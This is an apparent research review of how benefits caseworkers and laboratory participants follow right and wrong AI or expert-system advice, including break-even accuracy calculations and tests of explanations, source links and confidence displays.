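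One question is whether a client over 60 who receives a disability or retirement benefit can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from her income. She can, but a client under 60 with no disability can't. Another is how to report a cash gift from a relative, which counts as income. In the benchmark, the money is assumed to be a gift, so the trial did not test the kind of question Joan's case raises, which is whether her £1,800 was a gift at all.

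Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 questions, drawn from 89 of the 770. The researchers asked them not to look anything up. They randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without advice, while the other 94 saw a suggestion beside every question. The suggestions appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing them, but the researchers had collected them beforehand from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. With the auditors' help, they had picked the most helpful right answer to each question and, for 35 questions, the most plausible wrong one.

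The researchers swapped right suggestions for wrong ones to set the advice at ten levels of accuracy, from 53 per cent (21 wrong out of 45) to 100 per cent. Both models are now out of date, but this matters less than it would in a test of one product, because the trial tested how people respond to advice of a given quality, whatever produces it. The 94 caseworkers were spread unevenly across the levels, with 51 seeing advice that was at least 96 per cent accurate and five to eight people at each of the seven lower levels.

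### What the caseworkers scored

| Advice | Accuracy of the advice | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 | 49% |
| Low quality | 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| Medium quality | 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| High quality | 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Unaided caseworkers answered half the questions correctly, compared with the 20 to 25 per cent expected from guessing. Advice of any quality raised the average score by 21 percentage points. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a summary by Chen, Esposito and colleagues for Nava, puts the improvement at 40 per cent, which makes sense only as a proportion of the original score. It also says that such tools help newer staff in particular. The trial gives little support for that, because years of experience were only weakly related to scores.

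The averages do not show how much wrong advice lowered scores. On the 35 questions that had a wrong suggestion available, unaided caseworkers scored 38 per cent. Those who saw the right suggestion scored 73 per cent, and those who saw the wrong one scored 18.5 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The fall was steepest on easy questions, where a wrong suggestion reduced the score from 75 per cent to 30 per cent, misleading most of the caseworkers who would have answered correctly on their own.

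Four questions had answers that depended on the client's circumstances, as the one about medical travel did. Unaided caseworkers got 33 per cent of these right, and after a wrong suggestion they got 7 per cent. Four questions is a small set, but the result is worrying. Human advisers are supposed to notice when a rule applies differently to a particular client, and they rarely did so here after reading a confident paragraph about the general rule.

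Afterwards the researchers asked caseworkers how much of the advice had been correct. The average guess was 76 per cent, and guesses had almost no correlation with the true figure (0.04). Caseworkers whose chatbot was wrong on 21 questions were about as likely to think well of it as those whose chatbot made no mistakes. They also did not follow good chatbots noticeably more often than bad ones. The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept the next suggestion was how often they had accepted earlier ones, so accepting advice looks more like a habit than a judgement made each time.

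The chatbot's advice did not save time. Caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with it and 38 without, and the small drop in reported mental effort could easily be chance. The advice did seem to help with tiredness. Unaided caseworkers got slightly worse as the test went on, while those with suggestions got slightly better, so some of the average gain came from helping people who were tiring. That may well be useful late in a busy day.

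### The accuracy at which advice starts to help

These scores can show how accurate a chatbot must be before it does more good than harm. Call the unaided score U, the score after right advice R and the score after wrong advice W. If the chatbot is right on a share p of the questions, caseworkers who use it will score p × R + (1 − p) × W on average. Advice breaks even when this equals U, which gives:

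p = (U − W) / (R − W)

For easy questions, the break-even point is (75.0 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7), or 81 per cent. Gosciak and colleagues published the scores but did not calculate break-even points.

| Questions | Number | Unaided | After wrong advice | After right advice | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 29.7% | 85.4% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% | 56% |
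| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% | 17% |

Suppose a chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time. On 100 easy questions, caseworkers using it would get about 69 right, instead of the 75 they would get alone. On 100 hard questions, they would get about 51 right instead of 22. The chatbot would lower their score on easy questions because they already answer most of them correctly, so there are few mistakes for it to correct and many right answers for it to spoil.

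The 81 per cent figure is uncertain because it depends on only four questions, and the ten-point gain from right advice on those four is too small to distinguish from chance. Across all the easy questions in the trial, the researchers estimated a gain of about six points, which would raise the break-even to nearly 90 per cent. The researchers also sorted questions into easy, medium and hard after the test, using the unaided group's scores, and only about 16 unaided people answered each question. Some questions probably counted as easy because those few people happened to score well. This would make the easy break-even too high and the hard one too low.

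Three questions don't have that problem, because the researchers chose them in advance and put them in everyone's test. Caseworkers scored 58 per cent on these questions unaided, 82 per cent after right advice and 25 per cent after wrong advice, so the break-even is 59 per cent. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any of the three figures in the table.

### Following advice without being able to judge it

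The break-even accuracy is close to the unaided score in every case: 81 against 75, 56 against 54, 17 against 22, and 59 against 58 for the three fixed questions. We would expect this if people accepted some suggestions and ignored others without being able to tell which were good.

Suppose a caseworker adopts the suggestion on 55 per cent of questions, whether it is right or wrong, and answers the rest as if alone. Scores with right and wrong advice should then differ by 55 percentage points, however hard the question is. The actual gaps were 56, 57 and 54 points. The same assumption predicts average scores of 57, 70 and 76 per cent for the groups with low, medium and high quality advice, and the actual scores were 57, 73 and 76. This fit agrees with the finding that caseworkers did not adjust to the quality of the advice, but it doesn't prove that they made decisions in the way assumed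 here, and individuals may have followed more or less than 55 per cent of suggestions.

Under this assumption, the break-even accuracy equals the unaided score, so advice helps only if the chatbot is more accurate than the caseworker. Caseworkers who could spot bad advice would do better than this assumption predicts. If wrong suggestions had lowered the score on easy questions only to 60 per cent, rather than 30, advice on those questions would have broken even at 59 per cent accuracy instead of 81.

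An office that wanted to act on this would give advice only on questions where its staff are weak. To identify those questions, it would first need to give staff a test like this one, because the auditors were not very good at predicting what caseworkers would find hard. Of the questions the auditors had labelled easy, 61 per cent were easy for caseworkers, and of those they had labelled hard, 52 per cent were hard.

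The break-even for easy questions should be compared with the chatbot's accuracy on those questions, not its overall accuracy. Of the 31 questions that proved easy, only four had a wrong suggestion in the trial, compared with 20 of the 30 hard ones. The researchers left out some wrong answers to balance the test, but the models seem to have made mistakes mostly on the questions people found hard. A chatbot that is 80 per cent accurate overall may therefore be well above 80 per cent on the easy questions. Nava's own chatbot got 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right. Newer models should do better, though a small one may not. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano scored 48.8 per cent on the English-language rules that leading models applied without a mistake.

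A second trial fits the idea that advice helps weaker users most, though it tested a milder form of help. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with eight deciding officers in Colorado's unemployment insurance office. In alternate weeks, the officers had a tool that suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for the claimant or the employer. They tried it on a sample of 200 past claims. Reviewers who did not know which questionnaires had involved the tool saw no average improvement in quality, and the tool did not save a significant amount of time.

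Two of the officers, however, said the tool often helped them find topics they would otherwise have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred other officers' questionnaires to the ones these two wrote without the tool, but the difference disappeared when the two used it. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two people and the researchers selected them by their survey answers. All eight officers said the tool was useful, including those whose work it did not improve, so satisfaction is as poor a guide here as the Los Angeles caseworkers' estimates of accuracy were.

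### How the test differed from advice work

The ban on looking things up probably matters most. The 49 per cent score is for caseworkers answering from memory, but about 63 per cent of them normally use Google at least once a day, and many also ring or write to someone. If they would have scored 65 per cent with a search engine and ten minutes, a chatbot would have to be roughly that accurate before it improved on ordinary practice. The gains in the trial are therefore probably too large, and the break-even points too low.

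Wrong suggestions may have done more damage in the trial than they would at work. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong answers, and many real mistakes are less plausible. Caseworkers also saw suggestions whether or not they wanted them, whereas in an office they choose when to open a chatbot. Nava PBC reports that some staff in its 14-week pilot did not use the chatbot because they felt they already knew the answer. Skipping it protects them from wrong suggestions when they do know the answer, but doesn't help when they are confident and mistaken, and unaided caseworkers got almost half of the medium questions wrong.

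The suggestions also had no citations, whereas the real chatbot quotes the policy documents it draws on. A caseworker who can read the rule about medical travel might at least notice the words about age and disability. Experiments on citations, warnings and confidence scores can test whether people do notice such details. Gosciak and colleagues are testing citations in follow-up work, but they acknowledge that caseworkers may not have the time or motivation to check them.

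The multiple-choice format made the questions easier for both the caseworkers and the chatbot. When the team gave Nava's chatbot 89 of the questions without the answer options, its accuracy fell from 85 to 76 per cent, often because it focused on minor points and never answered the question. A real user would also have to describe the client's situation well enough to get a useful reply, a step the trial left out.

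Halfway through, an attention check told the caseworkers to pick an answer they would not otherwise have picked, and 37 per cent failed it. The researchers kept these people in the main results, arguing that distracted caseworkers are closer to real working conditions. That seems a fair choice, and it made little difference. Among those who passed, the break-even points were 86, 55 and 16 per cent. They were no better at recognising bad advice on easy questions, and if anything did slightly worse, at 24 per cent.

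### Whether ignoring good advice is a fault

Gosciak and colleagues were most struck by how much good advice caseworkers did not use. Caseworkers whose chatbot gave advice that was 96 to 100 per cent accurate scored only 76 per cent. On hard questions, people with a perfect chatbot scored 65 per cent, although copying its answers would have earned them 100. The researchers call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a much bigger problem than caseworkers following wrong suggestions. Studies of simpler tools have found similar shortfalls. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people an automated aid for a task with two possible answers. Aids that were 85 or 96 per cent reliable improved their performance, but earlier studies of such aids had found that people performed well below the best they could have achieved.

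The shortfall in the Los Angeles trial is real, but it may not be a plateau. Scores rose by three points between the medium and high quality groups, whereas people following a steady 55 per cent of suggestions would have gained about six. With only 17 people in the medium group, that difference could be chance. Among caseworkers who passed the attention check, the two groups were almost level, at 76.1 and 76.6 per cent, which supports the researchers' view that scores levelled off. But a straight line through all the results fits them about as well as the three separate levels do. Caseworkers may have kept ignoring the same share of suggestions, which would lose them more points as the advice improved.

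Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right, and over-reliance means following advice that is wrong. Copying all of a chatbot's advice would avoid under-reliance, and even the worst chatbot in the trial, at 53 per cent, was more accurate than the average unaided caseworker. But a caseworker who copies everything has handed the decision to the program. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition on which people rely on advice appropriately only if they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. It describes users who do well by following an accurate system in everything as "merely complying".

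The trial's results cannot show how often any individual caseworker relied on the chatbot appropriately. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines reliance as appropriate when someone who was wrong follows right advice, or someone who was right ignores wrong advice. To apply this definition, a researcher has to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. The Los Angeles caseworkers saw the suggestion together with the question, so nobody recorded their initial answers.

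*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends separating the marks people lose by following advice too often or too seldom from those they lose by failing to tell good advice from bad. A rough version of this for the trial compares the caseworkers with two imaginary ones. One copies every suggestion, and the other recognises every wrong suggestion and falls back on their own knowledge, which would be right about 38 per cent of the time.

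| Quality of advice | Actual score | Copying everything | Spotting every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| Medium | 73% | 87% | 92% |
| High | 76% | 98% | 99% |

With low quality advice, the caseworkers lost about 6 points by not copying and a further 14 by not recognising errors. With medium quality advice, the closest to that of Nava's chatbot, they lost about 14 and 5. So the researchers are right that once a chatbot is reasonably accurate, caseworkers lose more points by not using its good advice than by missing its errors.

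The caseworkers' independent judgement gave them little protection against a chatbot getting worse. Such protection could justify some loss of accuracy, because models change without warning. But the caseworkers ignored good and bad suggestions at about the same rate, so they would have beaten a caseworker who copied everything only if the chatbot's accuracy had fallen below their own 49 per cent. With the best chatbots, they gave up more than 20 points for protection that would seldom help.

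The caseworkers can hardly be blamed for this. They had no citation to check and no record of the chatbot's accuracy, so they relied mostly on their own memory of the rules. On the easy questions that memory was good and their independence was worth protecting, but they deferred to the chatbot too readily. On the hard questions they scored no better than guessing, so they had little judgement for the chatbot to replace, and clients were left with a guess when caseworkers ignored correct advice.

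For this reason, one of the researchers' suggestions seems too broad. They say perhaps caseworkers should not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible, and should properly cite or vet what they tell the client. Vetting is sensible, but a ban would help only if caseworkers then looked up the rule or asked a specialist. In a busy office, they might rely on memory instead.

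The researchers are right, however, that some mistakes matter more than others. A caseworker who encourages an application that will fail wastes an afternoon and raises someone's hopes, but one who accepts a chatbot's mistaken "not eligible" may send a client home without food assistance they were entitled to. The scores counted each mistake as one wrong answer out of 45. An office choosing a chatbot would do better to count the two kinds separately and hold advice not to apply to a higher standard.

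## Laboratory experiments on wrong advice and on designs that keep the user judging

The Los Angeles caseworkers followed right and wrong suggestions at about the same rate, but the screen showed them no source to check and no estimate of how likely each suggestion was to be correct. Laboratory researchers have tested features like these separately, by giving people some advice that the researchers know to be wrong and recording who notices. Their subjects are mostly students or people recruited online, and few of the tasks resemble a benefits claim. But the experiments can isolate the effect of a single feature, which is hard to do in a busy advice centre.

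### An adviser and a replacement for the same job

In the early 1990s, Yanqing Duan of Aston University built two expert systems for a business game in which students normally run a simulated manufacturing company. Duan (1993) describes both in *The use of expert systems for decision making in organizations*. The first, EXGAME, made the company's decisions with little human help. Duan then used it as the basis for ADGAME, which advised a human player who made the decisions. Because the job was the same, the two systems allow an unusually direct comparison between advising a person and replacing one.

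In *An analysis of expert systems for business decision making at different levels*, Edwards, Duan and Robins (2000) reported that the replacement system made decision making more efficient, while the advisory system saved its users no time. Saving time was the only benefit users had expected, according to Duan, Edwards and Robins in *An analysis of users' reactions to an expert advisory system*. Users doubted that the system would help them learn or make them more confident. ADGAME seemed to improve their decisions, but a player with an adviser still has to decide, and has to read the advice too. The Los Angeles chatbot saved no time either. An office that buys an advisory system to clear a backlog will probably be disappointed, and the easiest way for staff to save time is to accept the advice without reading it.

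EXGAME outperformed human players at operational decisions, the routine running of the company, but replacing people in strategic decisions proved impractical, according to *Experiences with EXGAME* (1998). These results from the 1990s are weak evidence about which decisions systems can take over now, since language models can at least discuss strategy.

A more lasting finding is that the two systems needed different knowledge bases. Duan expected to extend EXGAME into an adviser, or at least tested that idea, but found that parts of ADGAME had to be different. This is probably because a system that replaces the user needs rules that always end in a decision, whereas an adviser also needs information that helps the user disagree with it, such as its assumptions and the facts that would change the result. If so, a department would need to change the knowledge base of a program that refuses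 claims to make it advisory, as well as letting staff choose whether to accept its decisions.

Players were also reluctant to consult ADGAME when they had the choice, and the weakest potential users were the most reluctant. An experiment that shows everyone the advice will therefore overstate how much an office gains from an optional tool.

### Half the users never disagreed

In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) of the University of Groningen studied how 84 people judged advice from expert systems and from human advisers. When the argument was the same, people thought the expert system was more objective and rational than the human adviser. They also thought a problem was easier when the researchers attributed the advice to an expert system and set it out as if-then rules.

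Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, then tested what people do when the advice is wrong. Of 71 people, 36 agreed with the incorrect advice every time, and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, scored lower on recall questions and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had trusted the advice and hardly studied it. People's own answers determined their group, so the experiment cannot prove that low effort caused the agreement. The figures may also understate the problem, because someone who rejected only one piece of wrong advice counts among those who disagreed.

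The sense of ease is worrying in itself. An officer who finds Joan's claim straightforward because the screen already shows "refuse" has no reason to slow down.

It is less clear that people defer to computers in particular. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes evidence on both sides. In Dijkstra's work, people still preferred the expert system after seeing it make mistakes. In other experiments, people who saw an algorithm err relied more on human judgement, and people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation more often than a computer's. Researchers simulated decisions about Dutch teachers' jobs to compare the effect of an algorithm's prediction with that of a human expert's when each contradicted the other evidence. They found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite signs that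 it is wrong. Some apparent trust in computers may be trust in any adviser who sounds sure.

Professional knowledge does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a study of physicians reading electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Correct advice from a program made the physicians more accurate, but incorrect advice made them far less accurate than they were alone.

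In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, written in 1989, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) had already used probability theory to explain such results. They found that the value of an aid depends heavily on whether the user can identify when the aid, or the user, is likely to be wrong. Suppose an officer is right 60 per cent of the time and a program 80 per cent. An officer who follows the program on a random half of the cases will be right 70 per cent of the time, and would do better to follow it always. Lehner and colleagues call considering the advice "counterproductive" when the user cannot tell which cases to follow it on. They also show that a person can do worse with an aid than alone, even if the aid by itself is much better than the person. That would happen if Joan's officer overruled the program on the arithmetic and followed it on the headstone.

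A good design should therefore help users to tell which advice is wrong. Making them generally more trusting or more suspicious is not enough.

### Answering before the advice appears

One proposal is to make people commit to their own conclusion before they see the program's advice. They then have to think about the case, and they have something to compare the advice with. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a term that also covers other deliberate interruptions, such as asking users why a suggestion might be wrong.

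Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used this sequence with 27 people, who each attempted up to 16 visual puzzles by working out which panel completes a pattern. They answered alone, could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. The screen showed that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time in the past, so they were leaving a lot of good advice unused.

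The more confident people were at the start, the less likely they were to switch to a conflicting AI answer. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale cut the odds of switching by 42 per cent, so the odds for somebody who started at 5 were about a fifth of those for somebody who started at 2 (0.58³ ≈ 0.20). This protects good answers as long as confident people are usually right. If an officer is certain about the capital rule but mistaken, answering before seeing the AI's advice may make the mistake harder to correct.

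Everyone in that experiment answered first, so it can't show whether they did better than people who saw the advice immediately. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises more directly relevant experiments. In tasks with a single decision, forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three forcing functions failed when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among those low in "need for cognition" (enjoyment of effortful thought), who presumably needed them most.

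*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. If a design makes benefits officers fill in one box before they can reach the next, an officer with a queue of claims could easily type anything into the first.

Even so, recording people's first answers lets researchers count how often they switch to the AI's answer, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains. For numerical judgements, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between their first answer and the advice. If an adviser puts Joan's chance of winning a challenge at 20 per cent, the program says 60, and the adviser settles on 30, the weight is 10/40,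 or 25 per cent. An office could use the same records to look for substitution in practice, especially if it also checked which switches were right.

### Reasons that users can check

Reasons are supposed to let a user find the fault in a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on 308 American adults, who answered eight factual questions with two possible answers each. A fictitious chatbot called Theta suggested an answer to every question. It was right on four and wrong on four, but participants were not told this. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

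| Shown with the answer | Score when Theta was right | Score when Theta was wrong | Expected score if Theta were right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 60% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 69% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 67% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, using the accuracy of Nava's chatbot on multiple-choice questions and assuming that people would respond to each answer in the same way.

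The explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Without links, agreement with wrong answers rose from 78 to 83 per cent. Theta did not cause all of that agreement. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot got right, so many participants would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. The explanations had a much larger effect on curiosity. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation or links, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65 per cent of the time, and an explanation reduced this to 28 per cent. For an adviser, that could be the more serious harm, since asking the department a follow-up question is one way to discover a mistake.

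Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They split 80 people into four groups of 20 and gave each person ten questions, with an AI that was right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
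| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In this experiment, the AI-written explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and the group given them was the only one to beat the AI's own score of 60 per cent. The same kind of support did not have this effect in a separate experiment with 100 people solving visual puzzles. People with AI-written explanations recovered from only 16.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes, the lowest figure for any type of support, though the differences between types could be due to chance.

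The results probably conflict because some explanations were easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare the explanation with the text and see where the reasoning goes wrong. A paragraph about a visual pattern is harder to match to the picture, and few people can check a population figure from memory. AI Watchdog cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

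Theta's own mistakes fit this account. Three of its twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and these misled fewer people than the consistent ones. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers could spot this contradiction without knowing any geography, because 213 is about half of 430.

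In the LSAT experiment, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes even with the best explanations. The groups were small, and none worked without AI, so the results do not show how much the advice helped overall.

### Students in the place of immigration officers

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment closer to benefits work. Participants received the relevant legislation in advance, then granted or refused 30 applications for asylum or residence in the Netherlands. Some worked without advice. Others saw a recommendation from a rule-based program and could inspect its rules and the facts it had used. A third group saw a recommendation from a machine-learning program, which infers patterns from past cases, with a level of certainty but no reasons.

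| Participants | No advice | Machine learning | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 21.2 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| More experienced | 25.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| All | 23.2 | 24.7 | 25.8 |

These are average numbers of correct decisions out of 30. Half of each program's recommendations were wrong, which is no better than chance when the choice is between granting and refusing, so participants cannot have improved by following the program indiscriminately.

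With the rule-based program, the Dutch participants made an average of 4.2 mistakes. Even if all of these came from accepting wrong recommendations, they accepted at most 28 per cent of the fifteen wrong ones on average. In Los Angeles, caseworkers missed the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time after a wrong suggestion. The comparison is rough, because the questions were different and the caseworkers had more answers to choose from. But the Dutch participants could consult the law, while the caseworkers answered from memory.

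Janssen and colleagues attribute the rules' advantage over machine learning to transparency. Judging by the numbers, the rules may also have been more useful than the recommendation, because they reminded people what to check. If so, Joan's officer might do as well with a screen that shows the capital rule and the assumption about whose money it is, but not the word "refuse".

The results warrant caution because the team could not recruit enough immigration service decision makers, so most participants were master's students preparing for government work, with only a few civil servants. The "experienced" group included international students who had applied for a Dutch visa themselves. Some of the planted mistakes were obvious, and several people gave up because the task took too long, so those who finished may have been more patient. Still, even the experienced participants missed some mistakes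 when they could see the rules.

In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, 529 people played a decision game with an intelligent assistant. Those who said they knew the task well reported more trust in the assistant but followed it less. Explanations swayed only people who reported very little familiarity with the task, yet the paper also found automation bias when people who reported more familiarity saw explanations. These findings are hard to reconcile, and they make it risky to assume that experienced officers will read a program's reasons critically.

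### Links and quoted passages

A source lets the user check an answer against something other than the AI's own account. In the Theta experiment, links to sources, unlike explanations, both raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. For answers without an explanation, agreement rose from 67 to 73 per cent when Theta was right and fell from 78 to 68 per cent when it was wrong. Participants took about 11 seconds longer with links when Theta was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. They probably spent some of the extra time resolving contradictions, since 45 wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when its sources contradicted it.

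People clicked on at least one link in only 22 to 28 per cent of cases, and several said that Theta seemed more credible simply because it gave sources. When Theta was wrong, people agreed with it more often than not, and links without an explanation still raised their confidence, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. So links can prompt some advisers to check an answer, but they can also reassure advisers who don't check.

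Adding an explanation to the links removed most of their protection against wrong answers. It raised the score by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. An explanation therefore improves the overall score only if the chatbot is right more than 8.7 / (8.7 + 6.5), or 57 per cent, of the time. Good chatbots are well above that, so links with an explanation score best in the last column of the table. But users also accept slightly more of the wrong answers than they do with links alone. An office might accept this for questions about how to report a change of address, but prefer links alone when the answer is "not eligible".

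Quoting the relevant sentence word for word might help people who never click links, because it would already be on the screen. The Theta experiment used only links, so it supports this idea indirectly at best.

The experiment also made it easier to catch a wrong answer by checking its sources than it would sometimes be in an office. Its links came from a separate AI search engine, and the researchers found that they were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they could contradict a wrong answer. If a retrieval-based assistant gives a wrong answer because it has fetched last year's guidance, the passage it quotes will match that answer and seem to confirm it.

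Questioning the chatbot further was a poor substitute for checking its answers. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried them again using follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. People reached a right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT eleven times, and in seven of those cases they had looked at its sources.

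### Stated confidence and withheld advice

A confidence figure can help users decide when to check an answer more carefully only if it is lower when the answer is wrong. Cohen and colleagues tested this by showing people the AI's probability for each possible answer. On the visual puzzles, people shown the probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes and had the highest overall score, 60.5 per cent, although again the differences between types of support could be due to chance. On the LSAT questions, they scored 47.0 per cent, slightly below people who saw only the AI's answer. They rejected more of the AI's wrong answers but also more of its right ones.

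The probabilities came from a specialised puzzle-solving program in one experiment and from ChatGPT-5 in the other, so the quality of the figures may explain the difference as well as the type of task does. In benefits work, an officer also cannot learn from "80 per cent confident" which fact is in doubt. A statement such as "This assumes that the £1,800 belongs to the claimant" is more useful, even without a percentage.

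The program could also show advice only where it is likely to help. Cohen and colleagues approximated this by calculation, using the answers of the people who had seen probabilities. Where the AI's first choice was well ahead of its second, they replaced the person's answer with the AI's, and otherwise they kept it. This raised the score from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent. The whole gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, while the share of its mistakes that were corrected fell from 37.5 to 31.2 per cent.

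That arrangement partly replaces the user's judgement, since the AI decides every case in which its lead is large enough. It also doesn't show how people behave without advice, because the participants had seen the AI's answer to every puzzle. In a benefits office, the program might do the arithmetic and give no recommendation when the claim turns on the meaning of a word such as "partner". An officer might then take the empty box to mean that the program found no problem. A short message that the program has not assessed the point would prevent this, unless it appeared so often that officers stopped reading it.

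### Objections to a draft and practice on known errors

A program that criticises an officer's draft should keep the benefits of having the officer answer first, without making them read advice on every claim. Whether this works depends on how people react when a program contradicts them.

Experiments on detecting lies are not encouraging. Novices and law-enforcement professionals both became more accurate with a program's help, but they tended to ignore its answer when it differed from their own. The professionals often did not even look at the program's explanations. In another experiment, 178 specialists, including 44 from Frontex, the European Union's border agency, judged whether someone was being deceptive, and a program immediately gave the opposite answer. The researchers had tried to make the program less threatening beforehand, which made the specialists more objective about it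 but no more accurate.

These programs contradicted a conclusion about someone's honesty, which is hard to verify. An objection such as "the bank statement shows £2,700 and you have entered £900" is much easier to check and gives an officer less reason to feel insulted. Giving people less information also does not always make them think more. AI Watchdog describes an experiment in which partial solutions reduced people's reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it further.

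Training with examples of the program's mistakes is meant to show users what a wrong answer looks like, so that the same person can follow its advice on one claim and reject it on another. Janssen and colleagues recommend training decision makers to find mistakes, but did not test such training. Telling users whether the program was right may not be enough. In an experiment on bail decisions, laypeople learned after each case whether the program had given good advice. They became no more likely to follow it, although it was slightly more accurate on average than real judges. Showing users mistakes could also fail to teach them when to follow the program. Logg and colleagues describe evidence that some people went on preferring a program after it erred, while others turned away from it.

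For that, staff would need practice on particular kinds of mistake, such as a program counting money held for a relative as the claimant's own. Someone who knows the relevant law has to write those examples, as the auditors did for the Los Angeles trial. Because language models can change without notice, staff trained on past mistakes could end up checking for the wrong ones.

### People with AI compared with the better of the two

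Across all these designs, people usually do better with advice than alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 70 per cent of people without it.

In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers had found a shortfall of 0.23 in 2024, with mostly older kinds of AI, so more capable models have not removed the problem. The comparison slightly overstates the shortfall, because the higher score in a small experiment may be partly luck, but that alone seems unlikely to account for the gap.

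*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 analysis, people and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone where the AI was better. We would expect this from Lehner and colleagues' argument, since people who know more than the program are better placed to notice its mistakes. As models improve, they will overtake people on more tasks, and the shortfall could grow even if people's own scores keep rising.

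The same paper describes a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of their own. An officer could make the second mistake by taking a program's agreement as separate confirmation that Joan has £2,700 in capital, when the officer and the program have both read the same bank statement.

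Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, whether the comparison was with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. Explanations were also associated with a larger improvement over people alone. This is consistent with the Theta experiment, because an explanation that increases agreement with every answer will raise the average score if most of the answers are right, but can also make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

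These patterns come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain them. AI agents also did the searching and reading, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis excluded rule-based aids, so it is a better guide to retrieval-based assistants than to expert systems.

Researchers can calculate these scores only for tasks with a measurable result, such as a correct answer or a faster time, which excludes deciding whether the £1,800 was Joan's. Taken alone, the pooled results would support removing the person wherever the AI is better, but they don't cover decisions like this one.

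### Months of use

Participants in the Theta experiment typically finished in 15 minutes, and the longest sessions in the Dutch immigration experiment lasted about 75, but an officer may use the same program for years. *Use and Effectiveness of an Analogy-Based Expert System* (Barton, Rajkumar and Randolph, 1990) gives an early indication of how much people's use of a program can change over a longer task. The program retrieved past decisions and results for players of a business simulation, and players who used it did better. They used it most at the start and little or not at all near the end. Barton and colleagues inferred that it was more useful for early strategy than for later operations. Players might also have learned all they could from it or lost patience with it, and an office that only counted logins could not tell which of these explanations was right.

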